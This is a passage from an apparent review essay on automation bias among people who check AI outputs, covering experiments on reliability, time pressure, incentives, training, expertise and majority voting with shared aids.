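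These are differences in difficulty, and not necessarily in automation bias. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so we cannot know how many people would have chosen the wrong figure without them. The table and the rules were on the screen, but someone who does not understand a rule cannot use it to recognize a wrong suggestion. In the pharmacy, the equivalent would be an answer that accurately quotes a medicine's adult dose when the question is about a child. A rater who looks up the dose will find the same number in the reference and may pass the answer.

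In Beck and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong figures and 55 seconds on tables with right ones. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who caught the false diagnosis had slowed down. Beck's averages combine people who caught the error with people who missed it, and typing the right value took some of them extra time. It is still surprising that the average was no higher when the figure conflicted with the table.

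### Language models under a time limit

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) varied how much time people had and when they could use a language model. The 393 participants read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and wrote an essay defending a decision about a civic problem. They had 10 or 30 minutes. One group could use a chatbot throughout, one only in the first third of the time, one only in the last third, and one not at all.

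With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, the people who began alone did better. Those who had started with the chatbot also remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved the essays of people who began alone but hardly helped those who had the chatbot from the start.

This was a writing task, and the scores mainly reflect the arguments that people drew from the documents, so they do not show how often anyone accepted a mistake by the chatbot. Still, the result suggests that extra time may be of limited help to raters who see a machine's verdict first, because they may not use it to look for evidence against that verdict. Asking raters to judge the answer before they see the verdict might make better use of the time, and Swaroop and colleagues' results with puzzles are consistent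 with this. But judging the answer first takes longer, so it is hardest to adopt where deadlines are tight.

A time limit could also affect aids for text differently from aids in a cockpit, because a rater has to read a critique, while a pilot can take in a warning light at a glance. Every aid in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment made raters slower. Under a strict limit, raters might ignore a long critique, which would increase under-reliance, or skip the argument and copy the final verdict. An experiment on hurried raters would need to separate these responses, because both would save time but have opposite effects on agreement with the aid.

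Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, Beck and colleagues' reviewers and Zhi and colleagues' essay writers all did one task at a time. The central finding about workload in the flight simulator was that a competing task made people less watchful, and none of these experiments tests whether it does the same to people who judge text.

Raters who score one answer on several criteria may already have competing tasks. If an aid checks the facts while the rater judges tone and completeness unaided, the setup resembles Parasuraman and colleagues' simulator, with one automated task and two manual ones. To test the attention account, researchers could ask some raters to judge only accuracy and others to judge tone and completeness as well. In each group, half the raters would work without an aid and half would use one that misses some of the false sentences. If the account applies to text, the aid should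 increase missed errors more among raters who judge all three criteria.

The effect of workload might be smaller than in the simulator, where a malfunction disappeared after ten seconds and a distracted participant lost the chance to catch it. A false sentence stays on the screen, so a rater with more to do can stay accurate by taking longer. Experimenters should therefore record how long raters take and pay them for their time, because raters who earn a fixed sum per answer earn less per hour when they slow down.

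## How reliable the system is

A rater with plenty of time may still not use it to check outputs carefully if the system is nearly always right. Whether that is complacency depends on the system's actual failure rate, but the rater has to act on her estimate of that rate.

### Actual, stated and estimated reliability

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers' questions, and a rater checks the answers before they go out. Last month 90% of the answers were right, which is the model's actual reliability on those questions. Its stated reliability, in the vendor's brochure, is 97%. The rater remembers a few embarrassing mistakes and would guess 80%. Such estimates can be well off even after long use, as when the students in Skitka's flight task underestimated their aid's reliability.

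Besides the model's average reliability, it matters how constant that reliability is and how rare errors are among the answers the rater sees. The model could be right 90% of the time every week, or alternate between 99% and 81%. The bank can make errors more common without changing the model, by sending the rater only the doubtful answers or by planting mistakes.

Rare errors make reliability hard to estimate from experience. If a model is right 98% of the time, a rater who checks 50 answers has a 36% chance of encountering no errors. She also learns only from the errors she notices. If she catches 30% of them, the model will seem right 99.4% of the time.

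An aid that flags errors has one reliability for the sentences it flags and another for those it leaves unmarked. Suppose it checks 1,000 sentences, 50 of them false, and flags 40 of the false ones and 60 true ones. It is right about 930 sentences, so its overall reliability is 93%. But only 40% of its flags are right, while 98.9% of the sentences it left unmarked are true. A rater should check the flagged sentences carefully and can mostly rely on the aid for the rest.

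People seem to judge an aid's alarms and its silences separately. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier experiments and found that people obeyed more alarms without checking when more of the alarms were genuine, and accepted silence without checking more often when it was more trustworthy. In one of Schuler's own experiments, 125 people looked for threats in images while tracking a target, and they also adjusted to alarms and silences separately. In a later study, participants who were told the aid's reliability in advance adjusted only slightly faster than those who had to learn it, probably because everyone got feedback after each trial. Being told the reliability may matter more to people who rate text, since they often never find out whether they were right.

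### Constant reliability and single failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the effect of constant reliability in their flight simulator. The automated routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions for some participants and 56.25% for others. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine switched. The switching routine averaged about 72%, halfway between the two constant levels, so average reliability does not explain the difference. Perhaps the changes kept people from getting into the habit of ignoring the gauges.

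The difference disappeared when monitoring was the only task, so it is less relevant to raters who judge one text at a time. Raters may also fail to notice that a model has become less reliable, which may be why three early errors had no effect on Beck and colleagues' reviewers.

*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) studied automation that failed only once in a session. People were less likely to notice the failure late in the session than early on. Many of Manzey and colleagues' participants accepted a wrong diagnosis after a long run of right ones. These results show that people often miss a rare failure, but measuring how much its rarity contributed would require a comparison with people who met failures more often.

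### The 70% figure

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, estimated how unreliable an aid can be before people do better without it. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, describe the method in a reanalysis for the US aviation regulator. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from 16 studies. They scored a comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of ±2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. A line fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. (Some accounts give the range as 70% plus or minus 14 points, perhaps because this interval is 14 points wide.)

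Scoring by significance has a drawback, since a large study can make a trivial difference significant and a small one can miss a large difference. Rein and colleagues therefore measured the size of each effect in standard deviations (d). They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used, and obtained this line:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The line fitted to the aids' effects on performance crosses zero at 65% reliability, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in the effects. The only aids that made people perform worse came from two of the twelve studies, both by the same research group and with similar simulated flying tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate.

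The individual results suggest that reliability was not the only factor. In both studies with negative effects, people were doing several tasks, and the aided one was not their priority. In the studies where the aided task was the only one, even aids that were right 67% to 75% of the time improved average performance, often by more than a standard deviation. The kind of mistake may matter too. One of the studies with negative effects included two aids that were each right 60% of the time. The aid prone to false alarms lowered performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures, while the aid prone to misses had no significant effect on either.

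The 70% figure is therefore probably a rough description of busy operators in a few simulators. The threshold should also depend on how well people do without the aid, since someone who is right 95% of the time has little to gain from an aid that is right 80% of the time.

The figure has no clear meaning for unassisted rating, because without the model's output there is nothing to rate. It can apply to assisted rating, and Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment tests it there. Their system was right on only 60.5% of the sentences that aided raters judged, yet raters were no less accurate overall when shown its reasoning and verdicts than without an aid. This result is hard to reconcile with a threshold between 63% and 77%, but it is consistent with Rein and colleagues' wider interval.

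### Errors caught and errors let through

Suppose two models each write 1,000 outputs, and raters correct every error they catch. The first model is right 80% of the time, and its raters stay alert and catch 70% of its errors. The second is right 98% of the time, and its raters have relaxed and catch only 30%.

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 20 |
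| Errors caught | 140 | 6 |
| Errors let through | 60 | 14 |
| Final accuracy | 94% | 98.6% |
| Improvement due to the raters | 14 points | 0.6 points |
| Error rate that the raters would report | 14% | 0.6% |

A study of detection would conclude that the more reliable model has made its raters much worse. A study of final accuracy would conclude that the more reliable model is clearly the better choice. Both would be right. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give the general formula, where p is the model's error rate and q is the share of errors that people catch:

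final accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q)

Final accuracy matters most when customers will receive the outputs and every error does about the same harm, but the share of errors caught matters more when the raters are there as a safeguard. If the second model is used on a subject where it is right only 80% of the time, and its raters still catch 30% of errors, they will miss 140 errors in 1,000 outputs.

The detection rate also matters when researchers use the ratings to evaluate the models. The first model makes ten times as many errors as the second, but raters would report about 23 times as many. Raters who check less carefully as a model improves will therefore overstate the improvement.

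The formula assumes that raters never make a right output wrong, and that assumption becomes less safe as the model improves. If raters wrongly change 2% of the second model's 980 right outputs, they add about 20 errors while removing six. That leaves about 34 errors, compared with 20 if nobody had checked. The same 2% would barely matter for the first model, because raters would add 16 errors while removing 140.

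Noticing an error also does not guarantee a better final judgment. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts usually agreed less with the planted errors than with the correct ratings, but they revised their own ratings about as often in both cases, 21% of the time when the system was wrong and 17% when it was right. Keeping their own rating may have been the correct response to a planted error, so the low revision rate isn't necessarily a failure. But we can't infer how accurate the final ratings were from how well the experts spotted errors.

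### Groups that saw different error rates

The figures of 70% and 30% in the example are invented. To find out whether raters catch a smaller share of errors when a model is more reliable, researchers would have to have different groups rate outputs from models with different error rates.

Experiments with language models often vary whether individual answers are correct, not how reliable the system is overall. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), each participant answered eight questions with help from a model that was right on four of them. This shows how people respond to right and wrong answers, but not how reliability affects those responses, because the model was 50% reliable for everyone.

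*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied the error rate between groups. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

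The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who cared only about their expected earnings, and expected the tool to succeed as often as before, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents, compared with 20 in this simple calculation. Participants may have underreacted to the error rate, but they also had to write the instructions themselves, so their bids partly reflect confidence in their own skill and willingness to make the effort.

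The experiment shows that the more often people see a generative tool fail, the less they want it. It doesn't test whether people check the tool's output less when it seldom fails, because participants could clearly see whether each diagram was right and didn't have to look for errors.

### Less effort under confident predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured effort directly. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true, and they explained this to participants. People could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at a larger prize, and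 learned the right answer after each statement.

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. The cockpit research would lead us to expect this reduction in checking. But people also gave confident predictions too little weight. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI whenever its probability was above 69% or below 33%. In the second stage, for example, people who saw a probability of 81% were right 78% of the time, three points less than if they had copied it. They improved on the AI's accuracy most when its probability was close to 50%. At 50%, where copying is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time.

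People relied on the AI enough to stop searching but not enough to follow it, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that removing people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. These estimates depend on a model of how people combine two sources, and the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance.

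Checking less did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people's own evidence would have led them to the right answer, with and without seeing the AI's prediction. Seeing it lowered this figure by 2.7 points when the AI was confident that a statement was false, and hardly at all otherwise. People can apparently check less without gathering much worse evidence, at least when a quick search settles most questions.

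Still, someone who always copies the AI's confident predictions will catch none of the errors in them. When people departed from an 81% prediction, they corrected some wrong answers but changed slightly more right answers to wrong ones. This lowered final accuracy a little, but an overseer who wants a person to find the AI's mistakes might accept that.

Agarwal and colleagues varied the stated confidence from one statement to the next within a single system, so they did not test how people treat a system that is more reliable overall. They also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, with web access. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people saw every prediction and made the final decision, accuracy would fall to an estimated 83.0%. If only the 13.9% of statements with the least certain predictions were left to people, accuracy would be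 an estimated 86.7%, slightly higher than Sol's alone. Nobody judged statements with Sol's help, so these estimates assume that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's.

Even Sol's actual reliability is uncertain. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that the answer key was wrong or the question was ambiguous in 12 of them.

### The cost of looking for rare errors

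Checking less when errors are rare may also be rational for the rater. Suppose a careful check takes 10 cents' worth of time and catches 70% of errors, approving everything takes no effort, and the employer pays a bonus for each output that ends up correct. With an error rate of 20%, a check raises the chance of a correct result by 14 percentage points (0.2 × 0.7), so the rater gains from checking only if the bonus is more than about 71 cents. The bonus would have to exceed $7.14 at an error rate of 2% and $71.43 at 0.2%.

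Yin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as the error rate p falls. More complex pay rules can slow this growth, but no rule that depends only on observed accuracy can stop it. Neither checking a random sample of the work nor paying people for agreeing with each other avoids the problem.

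Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon earlier called a version of this the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Wharton's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation might rationally respond by dropping human review and accepting occasional failures, or even by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors and pay people for correcting them. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, a bonus of $2.86 for each correction makes the same 10-cent check worthwhile, even if the model itself never fails. The employer then pays an average of about 10 cents per output. But the planted errors have to resemble the model's own mistakes, or raters will learn to look only for the planted ones. An employer can easily change a label or a date, but it would be much harder to produce large numbers of outputs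 with a missing warning or a subtly unfair argument.

The theory is too simple because it assumes that raters care only about money and effort. Agarwal and colleagues' participants had almost nothing to gain from checking statements for which the AI's prediction was certain, yet they spent about 60% as long on those as on the statements with the most uncertain predictions. They spent some of that time reading and clicking, but people may also check because they are curious or want to do the job properly.

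Effort also depends on how reliable people believe the system to be. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with an AI system. If the worker judges the system correctly, a better system always improves their joint output. If the worker overestimates it, they may reduce their effort so much that, over some range, a better system leads to worse results. A worker who underestimates it still benefits from improvements, but more slowly, because they spend too long on each project.

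The earlier example shows when such a reversal is possible. Suppose the first model improves from 80% to 85% right, and its raters, who think it is better than that, now catch 50% of errors instead of 70%. They let 75 errors through instead of 60. But if the model improves to 98%, it makes only 20 errors in total, so fewer get through than before even if raters catch none. Overestimating a system is therefore most dangerous when the improvement is modest and raters respond as if it were large. Qi and Wang's result is theoretical, and we don't yet know how often real workers behave this way.

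### One model, many reliabilities

These calculations treat reliability as a single number, but a language model's reliability depends on what we count and what we ask it. If 98% of its sentences are true and errors are independent, only about two-thirds of its 20-sentence answers will contain no errors. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system did far worse on the 280 sentences where it was least confident than on the rest, where it was right about 92% of the time.

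*From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI in legal work, contrasts language models with software that sorts documents for a lawsuit. The collection of documents is fixed, so lawyers can measure what share of the relevant ones the software found. A brief written by a language model is a single piece of writing, and the article argues that statistical methods do not apply to it and that a judgment about one output does not generalise to others. This goes a little too far, because a firm could have a model write hundreds of similar briefs and count the mistakes. But it is hard to decide which briefs are similar. A model that handles contract disputes well may do badly on those that involve foreign law, and nobody may know this until it has failed.

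People constantly have to guess how well a model will do a task, and they may use the wrong cues. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) investigates whether people rely too much on how hard a task is for humans. They expect a person who solves hard problems to manage easy ones, and may expect the same of a machine. But language models have failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" while doing well on tasks that most people find much harder. A rater who sees the counting mistake may distrust the model's other work too much, while one who sees only its success on hard tasks may not think to check a count.

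Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, not a significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the easy and hard tasks were versions of the same job that differed mainly in the number of boxes and whether the diagram branched. Easy and hard questions differ more for a rater at the bank. If she has checked 200 answers about branch opening hours and found them all correct, she has learned little about how well the model answers questions about repaying a mortgage early.

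According to the Wharton summary, people can oversee an unevenly reliable system with less effort when they can predict which tasks it does well and which it does badly. A model's own confidence can help raters find its weak spots. Jain and colleagues' system got roughly 236 sentences wrong, and a rater who checked only the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, 15% of the total, would find about 111 of those errors, or nearly half. The other 125 or so were among more than 1,600 sentences on which the system was more confident. Raters who save their effort for uncertain cases, as Agarwal and colleagues' participants did, would be least likely to look for errors among these.

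## Experience, training and a second rater

Someone who knows the subject can more easily find errors among a model's confident answers. A rater at the bank who used to work in its mortgage department might notice a wrong answer about early repayment even if nothing had made her suspicious. She might also improve after checking a few thousand answers, or after a course on how people come to rely too much on machines. Experienced staff often have subject knowledge, rating practice and training about automation bias, so the three are easy to confuse, but an employer has to obtain them in different ways. The bank could also have a second person check each answer.

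### Telling people about the two errors

Skitka's experiment on crews and training tested the effects of both instruction and a second person. In it, 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, did the same flight task as in the first experiment. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and told another that they had to. A third group also had to check every directive, but first heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each directive.

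Participants who had heard the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those who were only ordered to check and 3.84 for those with the normal training. Neither the order alone nor the "Verify" prompt had a reliable effect. None of these interventions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

Skitka reports that the explanation group did significantly better than both other groups. However, the reported test statistic (F = 12.80) does not match the reported averages and standard deviations, which give an F of about 3.8 if the groups were equal in size. With the lower F, the explanation and the order together still did better than the normal training, but the difference between 2.59 and 3.31 could be due to chance, so we can't tell how much the explanation added to the order.

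Instruction may have helped only with commission errors because people who receive a directive know when and what to check. To catch an unannounced event, they have to keep scanning the gauges while they track a target, and knowing about omission errors doesn't free any attention for that. Similarly, a rater who has taken a course on automation bias might examine flagged sentences more carefully without searching the unflagged ones. The prompt appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it didn't help people tell which ones to check.

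A language model's mistakes still misled physicians who had taken a much longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 participants had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

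Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received altered ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the unadjusted gap on those cases was about 23 points.

The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other.

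*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) did have an untrained group, though its participants were much younger. In a French school, 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half the prompts left out information that the model needed. After using one of these poor prompts, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time and the others 28%. The workshop pupils' judgments of whether an answer was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt, as they should.

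These results are more encouraging than the physicians', but the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and the researchers excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the test, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the workshop. Unlike Skitka's students, who only heard about the errors, the workshop pupils also practised evaluating answers, and the practice may have mattered more than the explanation.

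### Knowledge of the subject

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known clinical experiment on experience. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images, while a supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the paper's publisher, RSNA, gives the size of each experience group and the average length of practice in the most experienced group, which was more than 15 years.

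| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy where the suggestion was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. It gave only partial protection when they were wrong, because even the experts were then wrong more than half of the time. If a hospital's system was nearly always right, overall accuracy could therefore make its beginners look as good as its experts.

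Nobody in the experiment read the images without suggestions, so we can't calculate over-reliance. The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that includes the missing baseline. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's marks. On some scans, the system marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable without the marks and only 23% with them. The figures were 60% and 47% for moderately experienced readers, and 63% both times for very experienced readers.

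Beginners and experts read these scans equally well before they saw the marks, so experience seems to have changed how they reacted to a false alarm, not just how well they read scans. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the experts' apparent immunity may not hold up in a larger group.

Like raters of model outputs, the participants in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) read text rather than images. Twenty radiology residents read reports that ChatGPT had generated about 15 fictional patients and that two radiologists had checked. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either agreed with the radiologists or was deliberately wrong.

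The ten residents in their first three years chose the right management for 77.3% of patients when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The ten more advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. They also recognised the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 from the junior residents.

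With ten people in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, an error that someone who knew the subject could easily spot. A subtler error might have misled the advanced residents too.

Some of the junior residents' errors may not be automation bias. Even when the estimate was correct, they put only 57.3% of patients in the right BI-RADS group. The report they had contradicted the wrong estimates, but it was little use as independent evidence to a resident who could not interpret it. Deferring to the machine may be sensible for such a resident. The remedy would then be to teach them radiology, because warning them about automation bias would only direct them to evidence they don't understand.

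Knowledge can also lead people to ignore good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which physicians scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez also warns that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The same limits apply to all of the clinical experiments above, so the size of experts' advantage over beginners is less certain than the advantage itself.

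Giving raters this advantage would be harder. A radiologist may look at mammograms all day, but someone rating a chatbot's answers may go from mortgages to medicine to Roman history within an hour. On most of those subjects, the rater is closer to a novice than to an expert.

### Practice at rating

In Jain and colleagues' experiments, unaided raters were right on 75.1% of all the sentences in the first wave and 82.7% in the third, which drew on the same pool of people. Practice at fact-checking probably explains much of the improvement, but people chose whether to come back, and those who did may have been the keener or more able ones. Some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks.

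The improvement changed which aids were useful. On the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1%. Search results and quotations, which had helped before, no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the full display, with the system's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided raters.

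The likely reason is that the raters had improved and the system had not. Better raters judge more sentences correctly on their own, so the system's right verdicts correct fewer of their mistakes, and its wrong verdicts have more correct judgments to overturn. An employer who tests an aid on new raters should therefore test it again some months later.

Practice with an aid may have different effects from practice without one. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unaided detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain the drop. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had AI help only during training later found 74.7% of the cancers, slightly more than the 70.6% found by people who had it only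 during the task itself. Raters might also do better with an aid during training and none afterwards, but nobody seems to have tried this with fact-checking.

### Two people at one screen

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error.

This is surprising if we think of the second person as another chance to notice a problem. On average, participants missed 31% of the unannounced events. If the members of a pair had missed events independently and always spoken up when they noticed one, both would have missed only about 10% (0.31 × 0.31), or 0.6 events out of six instead of 1.85. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment should have detected a difference that large.

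The way the work was divided suggests several reasons why it did not appear. The pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to work through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems. Both looked at the same display, so when the aid gave no alert, neither of them got one. A co-pilot who noticed something had to interrupt the pilot, who then decided what to do.

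They may also have tried less hard because someone else was watching too, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which three-person groups looking for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. We can't tell which of these reasons mattered most, because the crew experiment changed all of them at once.

### Separate votes

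Combining several people's ratings did improve accuracy in Jain and colleagues' first wave. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average individual. (An appendix gives the majority's accuracy as 84.7%.) These raters worked separately and unaided, so they couldn't leave the checking to a partner and didn't have to persuade anyone else for their judgment to count.

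According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting works well only if individuals are right more often than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and made errors independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority was right 80.6% of the time, which suggests that these raters shared many errors even without an aid, probably because some sentences were hard for nearly everyone.

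More raters cannot remove errors of that kind. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this with a model in which S stands for everything that the voters have in common and p(S) for each voter's chance of being right, given S. As the number of voters grows,

probability that the majority is wrong → probability that p(S) < ½

A very large group voting by majority will get an item wrong exactly when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. In Beck and colleagues' emissions task, only 21% of participants correctly judged one such item, a correct figure that looked wrong. A majority vote among five such people would be right about 7% of the time.

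The same work gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n is worth, where γ measures the correlation between their votes:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

With a correlation of 0.2, five raters are worth about 2.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth fewer than five.

How often people make the same errors depends on what they have in common as well as how much. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that pairs of forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's predictions of world events, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. But forecasters who had merely received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, so seeing each other's predictions may not have caused the shared errors. If the result applies to raters, an employer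 can train them all in the same way without losing much independence, but should keep them from seeing each other's ratings until everyone has finished.

Discussion can also help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research in which social influence made groups more accurate and less polarized. To keep the benefit of independent votes, raters could judge separately first and then discuss only the items they disagree on.

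### Votes that share an aid

Keeping raters apart doesn't make them independent if they all use the same model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI help with forecasting as a new form of social influence, because many people privately consult a single authoritative source. Raters who work separately but read the same wrong verdict are in some ways like a pilot and co-pilot looking at the same display.

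The accuracy figures from Jain and colleagues' second wave can show how much this might matter. Suppose five raters vote on each of the 280 uncertain sentences. For simplicity, suppose also that a sentence's difficulty depends only on whether its verdict is right or wrong, and that the raters' errors are otherwise independent.

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
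| One unaided rater | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Majority of five unaided raters | 85% | 71% | 80% |
| One rater who saw reasoning and verdicts | 86% | 45% | 70% |
| Majority of five such raters | 98% | 41% | 75% |

The aid makes the average individual slightly more accurate but the majority vote less accurate. Where the aid's verdict is wrong, it pushes raters' accuracy from above 50% to below 50%, so majority voting magnifies their errors instead of cancelling them. A study that measured only individual accuracy would miss the decline in the majority vote.

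Results from the third wave suggest the same. Jain and colleagues report overall accuracy when the raters' majority vote decides the 280 sentences and the system's verdicts decide the rest. These totals imply that voting raised unaided raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74% to about 78%. Voting did not help raters who saw the full display. Their majority was right about 69% of the time, and the average individual 70%. There were fewer than four ratings per sentence, and the estimates come from rounded totals, so the comparison needs repeating with more raters.

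Showing raters the same evidence seems to do less damage than showing them the same verdict, because two people can draw different conclusions from the same quotation. In another experiment, all the raters saw the same search results and quotations, and voting raised their accuracy on these sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%.

Giving raters the same aid can also make their ratings look better than they are. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people for each excerpt. People who saw a language model's suggested labels often adopted them, so their mix of labels differed significantly from that of people who saw no suggestions. The task was subjective, so the suggestions were not necessarily wrong. But when the researchers used the assisted labels as the standard for evaluating the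 model, its score rose significantly, partly because its suggestions had influenced those labels.

A good aid can also reduce the errors people share. In *Tool and Trainer?*, AI help during diagnosis made individuals more accurate, left them with fewer errors in common, and increased the benefit of a majority vote. People share errors even when they work alone, and an aid that is right about the cases everyone finds hard removes some of them. But an aid can add shared errors when it is wrong and persuasive. An employer could look for these cases by having one or two of the five raters work without the aid, then checking the items on which they disagree with the others.

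## Checking a text without an independent instrument

If two raters disagree about when a bridge opened, someone can look up the date in a reference book, but no book can settle which of two plans for a research project is better. This difference matters because the usual definitions of omission and commission errors seem to depend on the person having been able to check.

### What the definitions take for granted

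A commission error means following wrong advice despite available evidence against it. In the cockpit experiments, accurate gauges supplied that evidence. Many open-ended outputs have no equivalent, so a rater who approves a bad one may have had no way to know better. If so, the approval is a mistake but not a commission error, and accountability or a lighter workload could not have prevented it by encouraging the rater to check, because no check was available.

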